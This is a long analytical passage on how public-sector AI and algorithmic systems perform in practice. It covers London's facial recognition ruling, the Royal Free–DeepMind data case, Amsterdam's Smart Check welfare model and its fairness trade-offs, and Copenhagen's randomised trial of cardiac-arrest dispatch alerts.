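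Officers stopped Thompson more than six months before the Met adopted the policy that the court examined. The judgment therefore does not establish that they treated him lawfully. According to Big Brother Watch, the Met paid him a settlement after he claimed damages, so no court has ruled on that question.

The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the Met had breached the equality duty. The judges refused to admit the claimants' expert reports by Professor Utley on how much of London the policy covered and how effective the cameras were, because neither subject would help them decide whether the rules were clear enough. They stressed that they were not judging the merits of facial recognition as a policing tool.

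| Question | South Wales Police (2020 ruling) | Metropolitan Police (2026 ruling) |
|---|---|---|
| Do clear rules limit who goes on a watchlist and where cameras go? | No | Yes |
| Is the use proportionate? | Yes | No challenge |
| Is the data protection assessment adequate? | No | No challenge |
| Did the force meet the equality duty? | No | No challenge |
| How much do the cameras reduce crime? | No finding | Court refused expert reports on effectiveness |

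The Met won on the only issue that the two cases share. The court's decision is not evidence for the Met's position on the equality duty, though that position may well be sound. The judges did say that, on the arguments and evidence they had heard, concerns about discrimination had not persuaded them that the policy was unlawful. Page regards the lack of an equality challenge as a lost opportunity, because the policy contains little to prevent the police from repeatedly choosing areas where many people from ethnic minorities live.

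The court also did not rule on how the Met applies its policy in practice. The judges accepted that officers may have used the same watchlist at two locations, although the Met is supposed to draw up a new list for each deployment. The claim did not cover particular deployments. The judges declined to consider how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling that speculation.

Both claimants have said they intend to appeal. LBC reported that Thompson would seek to challenge the ruling and that Big Brother Watch was raising money for the attempt. Thompson would need a court's permission to appeal, which the claimants' statements do not mention.

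### How useful are the cameras?

The Met's best-known evidence comes from a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, where it attached cameras to lampposts and similar structures. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. One of those arrested, a registered sex offender, received a two-year prison sentence. The Met planned to put similar cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026.

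The figures for London as a whole are larger. Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* cites the force's annual report, which counts 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025. More than a quarter involved offences against women and girls, such as rape and domestic abuse. The courts were looking for 549 of those arrested.

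These arrests have some value whatever happens to the crime rate. A court can't try a defendant who has disappeared, and a victim may be safer once the police have found the suspect. But the totals don't measure benefit in use, which requires a comparison with policing without the cameras. The police might have found some of the 173 people anyway, perhaps a few weeks later. The officers who stood near the cameras could have spent those hours on other work, which would also have led to arrests.

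Estimating the effect on crime would require more data. Researchers could compare changes in recorded crime in Croydon with changes in similar places that had no cameras, and check whether offenders had moved to the next neighbourhood. They would also have to separate the effect of the cameras from that of the extra officers on the street. The arrest totals provide none of this information, so they are compatible with a large reduction in crime or with none.

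Results can also vary greatly between deployments. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, reports that another force scanned more than half a million faces in London, with one false alert and no arrests. If that is right, crowd size is a poor predictor of arrests. The choice of watchlist and location probably matters more.

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested the accuracy of their facial recognition technology with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. South Wales Police also told Computer Weekly that its use of the technology had never led to a wrongful arrest and had produced no false alerts for several years. By contrast, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, reports in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police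 use* (2026) that Essex Police paused its live deployments after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Essex looked for problems and acted on what it found, which is at least part of what the Bridges ruling requires.

The ICO began its audits of police forces with South Wales and Gwent, and the ICO (2025) warned that the result did not give "the green light to all police forces". It said it would audit the Met, Essex and Leicestershire next. By the time it published its overall findings, it had made 107 recommendations to five forces, which accepted all of them at least partially, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. It advises forces to check that their systems are accurate and to reduce the risk of bias, six years after South Wales Police lost in court for not checking this.

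These audits provide more evidence of daily practice than the High Court's ruling does, because auditors examine what forces do with people's data as well as what their policies permit. But the audits check compliance with data protection law, so a force could carry out every recommendation and have no effect on crime.

### The police case and the civil-liberties case

Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, argues that policing will fail if the police can't keep up with criminals' use of technology (Digital Journal, *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones*, 2026). After the High Court ruling, he called live facial recognition one of policing's biggest breakthroughs and credited it with taking thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders off the streets (Metropolitan Police, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*). The software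 can compare everyone who passes with the whole watchlist, whereas an officer on patrol can't memorise hundreds of faces. For most passers-by, the scan takes a moment and leaves no record of their facial measurements.

Big Brother Watch objects chiefly to the scale. It says the Met scanned 4.2 million faces in a year, and it fears a city in which cameras routinely check everybody's identity. It would allow the technology only in the most serious cases. Carlo says she now avoids protests and public events where the police use the cameras. If many people do the same, the cameras will be keeping people away from public life, a harm that counts of false matches don't measure.

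The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how many crimes the cameras prevent, and better studies could narrow that disagreement. They also disagree about whether scanning an innocent person harms that person at all. If an instantly deleted scan does no harm to a passer-by, even a modest number of useful arrests could justify the Croydon pilot, provided that false matches were rare and officers dealt with them decently. If each scan is instead a small identity check, the police carried out 470,000 of them without suspicion to make 173 arrests, and the case for the pilot depends on how serious those arrests were. More accurate software would have helped Thompson, but it would not resolve the objection to scanning itself, because a perfect system would scan just as many people.

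An ICO official said there were "clear arguments" that facial recognition can help to prevent and detect crime, but added that a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest (Infosecurity Magazine, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*).

Parliament may soon take over some of these questions. The government plans a new legal framework for facial recognition and an oversight body with powers to enforce it. William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November. But he pointed out that the government had not yet explained how it would measure necessity and proportionality, or who would decide whether a particular use was effective and acceptable. At present the police can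 lawfully deploy the cameras without anyone having decided whether that use is effective.

### A kidney alert and 1.6 million patient records

In 2017, the Royal Free hospital in London began using a phone app called Streams. DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, built it to warn doctors about acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can be fatal if not treated in time.

An AI company made the app, but its alert used a fixed rule from the National Health Service rather than machine learning. The rule compares the latest level of creatinine in a patient's blood with earlier levels. Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product, so a sharp rise suggests that the kidneys are failing. The same legal problem could arise just as easily when a company tests a machine-learning model on patient records.

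Before the launch, the Royal Free had given DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients so the company could test whether the app was safe. The Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the hospital had broken data protection law, because it had not told patients enough about this use of their records and they would not reasonably have expected it. The Commissioner was also not satisfied that the test had required so many records. The ruling was against the hospital, which was legally responsible for the data, not against DeepMind.

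The regulator let the hospital keep using Streams and did not fine it. It required the hospital to establish a proper legal basis for any future tests, assess their effect on privacy and commission an independent audit. The law firm Linklaters carried out the audit and concluded in 2018 that the hospital's use of the app at the time was lawful.

Connell, Montgomery and colleagues (2019) later studied the app together with the specialist response team and treatment protocol that the hospital introduced alongside it, in *Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions*. They compared results at the Royal Free before and after the launch, and with results at a hospital that had not adopted the package. They found that staff recognised kidney injury sooner, but patients' kidney recovery and survival did not suddenly improve after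 the launch. Recovery improved gradually at the Royal Free, but the difference from the comparison hospital was not statistically significant.

A companion study of hospital patients, *Implementation of a Digitally Enabled Care Pathway (Part 1)* (Connell, Raine and colleagues, 2019), reports that specialists typically reviewed an alert within 14 minutes. It found no effect on kidney recovery. The average cost of care fell by £2,123 per patient (plausible range £222 to £4,024), not counting the cost of the technology.

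Streams was useful in that specialists heard about sick patients quickly and care probably became cheaper. The studies did not show that patients recovered better, and they could not separate the app's contribution from the response team's. This evidence also came two years after the regulator's ruling. When the Royal Free handed over the records, it could only hope for a benefit, which it could have pursued while telling patients what it was doing and sharing fewer of their records.

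## Why did Amsterdam's welfare algorithm fail after passing its reviews?

Unlike the Royal Free, Amsterdam did most of its checks before using its system on real applicants. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a system for screening welfare applications, and put it through almost every review that specialists in responsible AI recommend. In a 2023 trial on real applicants, Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, was right about as often, and appeared to be biased in a new direction, according to the journalists who later analysed the results. The city then abandoned it.

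### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can send it to the investigations department if something looks wrong. Investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant to city hall and sometimes visit their home unannounced. Meanwhile, the applicant may have to wait for the money. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

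The city wanted Smart Check to replace the caseworker's first look. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those investigated, and treat vulnerable groups more fairly than caseworkers did. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, so an early check can prevent a debt. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the project's purpose as preventing such debts rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. Officials also wanted to avoid another scandal like the childcare benefits affair.

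### How the model worked

The developers chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a model that adds up separate contributions from different pieces of information, so that staff could see what raised an applicant's score. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information, or *features*, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postcodes, which can act as a substitute for ethnicity. If an application scored above 0.56, the model flagged it for further investigation.

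The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, whose outcomes depended on the judgment of city staff. The city admitted that the resulting labels were open to interpretation. If staff had marked one group's applications as suspicious more readily, the model could learn to do the same, even without nationality as an input.

The past investigations also differed greatly from the usual mix of applications. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

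A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that half of the training cases were worth investigating, that 7% of live applications are, and that the two sets are otherwise alike. In the training data, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or about 1.27. Among live applications, those odds are multiplied by 7/93, which gives about 0.096, or a probability of just under 9%. A cut-off at that score would seem to mean "more likely than not", but it would flag people whose applications are about 91% likely to be fine.

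### The reviews and their forecasts

The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for Smart Check, lists five reviews and guides:

- a data protection impact assessment
- a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, which follows a Dutch method
- an AI impact assessment
- a quick scan of information security
- an ethics guide

The city also set limits on what the model could do by itself. One employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate it, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city gave staff training and written instructions to discourage them from trusting the model too much.

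In its automatic English translation, the entry forecasts that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now" on almost all sensitive characteristics. It also says the model can choose applications for investigation "better than a staff member", so that unnecessary investigations become less common. The city last changed the entry in September 2025, and it still contains these forecasts although it lists the system as "Out of use".

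Several bodies approved the system, including the city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte. None of them is a court, so their approval did not settle whether the system was lawful. They also had no evidence that it brought benefits in practice, because nobody had used it yet. The forecast of its effectiveness relied on internal tests, in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

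### The welfare recipients who objected

The Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare policy. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021 and answered its questions. Two more meetings followed. In March 2022, before the city had its first results on bias, the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it.

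The council objected that treating characteristics such as age as signs of fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the system lacked transparency and democratic control. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, told the journalists that she and her colleagues had wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them.

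Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's contribution valuable input on the system's design and use. The developers did remove age and other variables because of it. But the council had asked the city to end the project, and the city treated its objections as suggestions for improving it. De Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check and said there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but the objection about proportionality was substantive. Removing age from the model didn't answer that objection, and the city had no trial results that could answer it.

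The city council abolished the Participation Council in January 2024. According to the decision in the municipal gazette (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024), an evaluation had found that the arrangement was not working properly. The decision does not mention Smart Check. While the city prepared a replacement, it planned to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients.

### Four measures of fairness

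The city tested its first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

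The developers ran the same comparison on the caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before introducing an algorithm. The caseworkers were biased too, but they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Overall, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

"More likely to wrongly flag" can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model, and the last row of this table follows from them.

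| Measure | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate: share of the group that the model flags | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share: share of the whole group that it wrongly flags | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False discovery rate: share of its flags that are wrong | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive rate: share of people not worth investigating that it flags | 43.88% | 25.86% |
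| Base rate: share of the group worth investigating | 59.7% | 47.0% |

Three of the published measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. Both defenders and critics of the model could therefore cite accurate figures to support their case.

To obtain the base rates, let *p* be the share of a group that is worth investigating, so that 1 − *p* is the share that is not. Then:

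False positive share = false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

For non-Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is 17.68 divided by 43.88, or 40.3%, so the base rate is 59.7%. For Dutch applicants, 1 − *p* is 13.70 divided by 25.86, or 53.0%, so the base rate is 47.0%. These base rates are shares of the cases in the city's data, according to the city's own labels. They don't measure how many people in either group commit fraud, and if the labels were biased, that bias may account for part of the gap.

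The same equation shows why the measures can't all be the same for both groups. If the model had a false positive rate of 30% in each group, it would wrongly flag 12.1% of all non-Dutch applicants and 15.9% of all Dutch ones. As long as the base rates differ, the groups can have the same false positive rate and the same false positive share only if the model never wrongly flags anyone.

Other combinations also conflict. If the developers had equalised both the false positive rate and the false discovery rate (the false positive share divided by the flag rate), the model would have had to flag Dutch applicants almost a third more often than non-Dutch ones, although fewer of the Dutch applications were worth investigating. Even a perfect model, with no false positives in either group, would flag 59.7% of one group and 47.0% of the other.

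The city therefore had to choose which measure to equalise, and it chose the false positive share. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups, and it thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency. This choice is reasonable, but it does not give honest applicants in each group the same risk of being flagged. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, it would flag 37% of the non-Dutch applicants who were not worth investigating and 28% of the Dutch ones.

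### Reweighting the data

To reduce the gap, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. In an invented example, staff have marked 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants as worth investigating. The developers give each marked non-Western case a weight of 0.83 and each unmarked one a weight of 1.25, so that both sets count as 50. For Western applicants, they swap the two weights. The model then learns from data in which half of each group appears to be worth investigating. The labels on individual cases stay the same, including any that are wrong.

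When the city tested the new model, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. De Koning joined the team at this point and took the result as permission to continue.

The reweighting that brought this improvement also substantially increased the difference in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The first model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than people without children, and reweighting made that difference larger too. The city did not know this because it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

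Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned of a similar problem. He wrote that reweighting might make the model fairer to migrants overall while it still discriminated against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. Such bias is hard to detect because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups to check and leaves fewer people in each.

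Even when base rates differ, the gap between two groups can shrink on one measure without growing on the others. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it says that reducing the gap in false positive rates is mathematically certain to increase the gap in false discovery rates, flag rates or both. Suppose the city had taken the first model and dropped one in five of its flags on non-Dutch applicants at random. On average, their flag rate would have fallen to 42.4%, their false positive share to 14.1% and their false positive rate to 35.1%. All three figures would have been closer to those for Dutch applicants, and the false discovery rate would have stayed at 33.3%. This would be a bad policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and discards many correct flags. Different base rates do make equality on all four measures impossible, but the widening that Amsterdam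 saw was a result of this model and this method.

### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in 2023. The Algorithm Register gives the dates as April to July, Openresearch.amsterdam as April to August, and Lighthouse Reports as June to August.

Lighthouse Reports and Openresearch.amsterdam give different accounts of the results. According to Lighthouse Reports, the number of investigations rose, but they were about as likely to be justified as those chosen by caseworkers. It also reports that the bias reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but could not determine whether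 it discriminated.

The journalists' version is better supported, since they published their code and the city's aggregate figures. But they depended on the city to run their tests, because data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

A more basic problem for both versions is that the comparison with caseworkers may be unreliable. Lighthouse Reports says the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. According to the Pulitzer Center story, however, a human reviewed each application alongside the model. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any comparison relies on caseworker figures from an earlier period, and a change in the applicants could look like a change in performance.

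The pilot may also have been too small to show whether the model was biased. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 200 people. A 22% difference would then mean 110 women and 90 men. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. With fewer wrong flags, chance would be an even more plausible explanation. The model could still have been biased, but these odds help explain why the city called the result "inconclusive."

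In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Councillors discussed the evaluation in early 2024 and accepted his decision on 17 April. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the project to autumn 2024, which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts.

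### A calibration error, a good process or a bad idea?

Members of the team wanted to continue. De Koning suggested another 12 months of testing and refinement, and the journalists' analysis partly supports him. The pilot produced many more false positives relative to missed cases than the earlier tests had, which suggests that the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for live applications. The developers could easily have raised it, which would have reduced the number of investigations. If the model ranked applications well, a larger share of the remaining investigations would have been justified.

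A higher cut-off would not necessarily have removed the new bias, though, and Lighthouse Reports found it harder to explain why the bias had reversed than why the model flagged too many applicants. The developers would also have needed more live tests, in which real applicants faced investigation because of a model the city did not yet trust.

The shutdown can also count in favour of the city's process. Amsterdam compared its model with its caseworkers, limited the first live test and stopped when the results were poor. Rotterdam told the journalists that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. But Amsterdam ended Smart Check because of the pilot, after the formal reviews had allowed it to proceed. The Participation Council had asked the city to stop 20 months before Groot Wassink ended the project. By then the city had spent an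 estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, recalled discussing with a colleague how else the city could have spent the money, for example on more staff to contact residents in person. She and the other councillors had learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of work, and had no vote on whether the pilot should begin.

De Zwart thinks the city should never have tried the algorithm. In his view, the city used every tool that the responsible-AI field recommends on "something that is fundamentally a bad idea", because nobody can legitimately judge how people will behave from data about past behaviour. In November 2023 he advised the city to stop, arguing that the system carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. A pilot that clearly helped applicants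 could have answered the argument about usefulness, but not his objection to judging people from past data, which would apply even to an accurate model. De Zwart would prefer an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

Others would allow such systems within limits. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews algorithms for government ministries, accepts profiling welfare recipients only under strict conditions and without characteristics such as gender. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, studied fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. In *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she told Cursor, the university's news site, that fraud detection could be acceptable in some cases if an organisation "really" did it right. But doing it right is expensive, and she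 suspects that preventing fraud might be a better use of the money.

Weerts also found that fairness methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether it is justified. Bias tests therefore could not have made Amsterdam certain that its project would not discriminate unintentionally, however large the pilot. Groot Wassink had made the project conditional on that certainty, but De Koning conceded that the city could not "definitely" say there would be no such discrimination.

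The city's audit office had raised a related issue that autumn in a report on Amsterdam's rules for algorithms. It judged that the rules paid enough attention to 49 of 61 relevant risks. It also urged the city's executive to make decisions about the fairness of algorithms itself and to discuss with the city council how certain the city should be that an algorithm is free of bias. The executive accepted the advice in October 2023, after the pilot was over. Its reply, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), said that high-risk algorithms would in future need the executive's approval.

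Nobody held the caseworkers to the same standard as Smart Check. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that by stopping the pilot the city chose to return to a process with its own biases. Van der Vliet agreed that the old process was discriminatory and said the Participation Council had always thought so. The pilot had not convincingly shown that Smart Check was more accurate than the caseworkers or that it was no less fair, so the city had little reason to expose more applicants to it. If the pilot had shown both, the demand for certainty would have been hard to defend. Stopping the pilot still left the caseworkers' bias uncorrected. The city promised a report on that bias but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

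## How can an accurate medical system bring no measurable benefit?

Amsterdam's pilot left it unclear whether Smart Check was better than the caseworkers. Medical researchers can often get a clearer answer from a randomised trial, in which chance determines whether staff handle a case with or without the system. Copenhagen's emergency medical service ran such a trial on software that recognised more cardiac arrests than its dispatchers did. The software's alerts did not measurably improve the dispatchers' recognition.

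### A model that beat the dispatchers

In a cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood, and each minute without resuscitation cuts the chance of survival by roughly 10%, according to *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021), an expert assessment of the Copenhagen system. A dispatcher who recognises an arrest over the phone can tell the caller how to do chest compressions while the ambulance is on its way. But the Copenhagen dispatchers were missing about a quarter of arrests. The caller is a bystander who may be confused or panicking, and each of the service's 65 or so dispatchers gets only 10 to 20 cardiac arrest calls a year.

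The service worked with Corti, a Danish company, on software that turns the conversation into text and estimates every second how likely a cardiac arrest is. The estimate rises if, for example, the caller says the patient is unconscious or has blue lips. Once it passes a threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. The developers made the software ignore background noise, because passing buses and scraping chairs sounded too much like a dying patient's gasps.

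Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the model on recordings of 108,607 calls from 2014, of which 918 concerned arrests. The model recognised arrests in a median of 44 seconds, compared with 54 for the dispatchers. It recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers had missed and missed only 10 that they had recognised. Together they recognised 782 of the 918 arrests, or 85%, compared with 72% for the dispatchers alone. Given these results, a service could reasonably expect the alerts to help.

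The model did about as well on live calls in the later trial:

| Measure | Model, 2014 recordings | Dispatchers, 2014 | Model, live calls | Dispatchers, live calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

### The randomised trial

In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing the alerts helped dispatchers recognize cardiac arrest. The model processed 169,049 calls between September 2018 and December 2019, and limited server capacity kept it from processing about 57,000 more. Whenever the model flagged a suspected arrest in an eligible call, a program randomly determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert.

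The researchers randomised 5,242 calls in this way. They then excluded 4,588, most of them because the national register showed no cardiac arrest. Of the 654 confirmed arrests that remained, 318 had a visible alert and 336 had a hidden one.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they could see the alert and 90.5% when they could not. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .15). Recognition took an average of 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began giving resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of the calls with alerts and 61.9% of those without, which was not a significant difference either.

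The timing suggests that the alerts had little influence. On average, dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the cardiac arrest 20 seconds after the alert appeared, while those who saw no alert recognised it 22 seconds after one would have appeared.

### Why most alerts were false

As with the invented melanoma tool, most alerts were false because the condition is rare. Only 1,110 of the 169,049 calls, or about 0.7%, were cardiac arrests, and a specificity of 97.4% means the system raised false alerts on 2.6% of the others.

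- Correct alerts: 85.0% of 1,110 arrests is about 944.
- False alerts: 2.6% of the 167,939 other calls is about 4,366.
- Positive predictive value: 944 out of 5,310 alerts is 17.8%.

For half of its alerts to be correct, the model could have raised no more than 944 false ones, which would require a specificity of 99.4%. The dispatchers' specificity was slightly higher than that, so more than half of their suspicions were correct, although they missed more cardiac arrests than the model did.

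Even when an alert was correct, the dispatcher usually recognized the arrest without it. In the group with hidden alerts, the model raised 2,161 false alarms and flagged 336 confirmed arrests, of which the dispatchers missed 32. So only about one alert in 78 identified an arrest that the dispatcher missed. Some of the other alerts could still have helped dispatchers recognize arrests sooner, but in practice they did not.

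### Why the alerts changed so little

The alerts brought no measurable benefit partly because dispatchers already recognised most of the arrests in the trial. The trial included only calls that the model had flagged, and dispatchers often recognise the same arrests as the model. They recognised 77.5% of all arrests during the period, but 90.5% of the flagged ones when the alerts were hidden. Even if dispatchers had followed every alert, recognition could therefore have improved by at most 9.5 percentage points. This is slightly less than the 10-point difference the researchers had planned the trial to detect, a figure they took from the earlier comparison of the model with the dispatchers.

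In 22 of the 318 calls, the dispatcher failed to recognise the arrest even though the alert was on the screen. Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts and wrote that, in hindsight, they should have given the dispatchers more training. The lead researcher had introduced the system at four one-hour staff meetings, followed by a month in which every alert was visible.

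Hildt (2025) points out in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that nobody has studied why the dispatchers responded as they did. They may have distrusted an alert that came without reasons, since they could not tell from the screen whether it was right. Zicari and colleagues also wonder whether the display was too easy to overlook. The dispatchers had helped design it, and may have preferred one that did not press them to follow the software.

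Alert fatigue, in which staff stop reacting because so many warnings are false, is another possible explanation. The proportion of false alerts fits it, but the number of alerts fits it less well. If the 2,581 visible alerts were spread evenly among 65 dispatchers over 16 months, each dispatcher saw only two or three a month. Even at that rate, someone who has seen four false alerts out of five may discount the next one.

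The same dispatchers also handled calls in both groups. If the visible alerts taught them to listen for certain signs, they may have become better at recognising cardiac arrests in calls without alerts too, which would make the system look less useful than it was.

If dispatchers had been forced to obey the system, then across both groups they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but they would also have sent a full emergency response to 1,519 calls that did not need one. That is 28 unnecessary responses for each additional arrest recognised, and it would have raised the number of ambulances sent out with lights and sirens by 2.7%. This might be worthwhile, depending on how many of the 54 patients would have lived and who else would have waited longer for an ambulance, neither of which the trial measured.

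### What the trial could not rule out

A non-significant result does not prove that the alerts had no effect. The researchers planned to analyse 712 arrests but analysed only 654. A standard calculation from their counts gives a 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points worse with alerts to about 7 points better. (The paper's outcomes table gives 93.7% instead of 93.1% for the group with alerts, which would move this range up slightly.) If the alerts had halved the number of missed arrests, a trial of this size would have had only about a two-in-three chance of a significant result.

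The trial also did not test whether more patients survived. The project's leaders told Zicari and colleagues that testing survival would have required either several emergency services or about eight years. The trial therefore supports a fairly narrow technical conclusion that the model was accurate but its alerts did not measurably improve recognition, instructions or speed.

### What the authorities had cleared

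The Copenhagen system is a weaker example of a "carefully reviewed" system than Smart Check. The Danish Patient Safety Authority approved the trial, and the researchers registered it with the data protection agency. But the regional research ethics committee waived the need for ethical approval, which does not show that it examined the alerts and found them acceptable. Only the dispatchers, not the patients, counted as trial participants, and they gave written consent.

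The ethics committee approved the earlier study, but that study used old recordings, so no alert could affect a patient. Neither the approval nor the waiver was a judgment on routine use. The service put the system into routine use in autumn 2020, when its status as a medical device was still unsettled. The system's accuracy had been public since 2019, but the trial's finding of no benefit did not appear in a journal until January 2021, after dispatchers had started using the system.

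### How common the gap is

Most published trials of medical AI report better results than Copenhagen's. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 randomised trials. Forty found an improvement in their main outcome, nine, including Copenhagen's, found no significant difference, four had mixed results and one found better results without AI. An earlier review, *Randomized Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Practice* (Lam, Cheung and colleagues, 2022), found a similar share of successes, 30 out of 39 trials.

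These proportions overstate what researchers know about benefits to patients. A trial counts as a success if the system improves the main outcome its researchers chose, which may be the number of polyps found or how often people use an app. Lam and colleagues judged that clinically relevant outcomes, such as a change of treatment or a death avoided, improved in 21 of the 30 successful trials in their review. Most of the trials they reviewed were also small, with fewer than 1,000 participants.

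One American trial in the 2026 review resembles Copenhagen's. The software found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records as standard practice did, but clinicians accepted only 22.1% of its alerts, and quality-of-care measures did not significantly improve. In another trial, of 6,848 emergency department patients with pneumonia, decision-support software cut the odds of death within 30 days by 38%. Ceccarelli and colleagues suspect that such tools work better as part of the normal workflow than as interruptions, but they acknowledge that no trial in their review tested this directly.

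The evidence is thinner in primary care. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, found only ten studies of AI tools in routine use. One tool, which analyses heart tracings, raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%, but this doesn't show that these patients lived longer or felt better. Two of the ten studies were trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither found a benefit. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) similarly concludes that the systems used in internal medicine change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

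Chatbots can show the same gap between accuracy and benefit. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much stronger models have replaced GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the scores are out of date. Doctors may still have trouble benefiting from the newer models, because a better model doesn't help a doctor who dismisses its correct suggestions.

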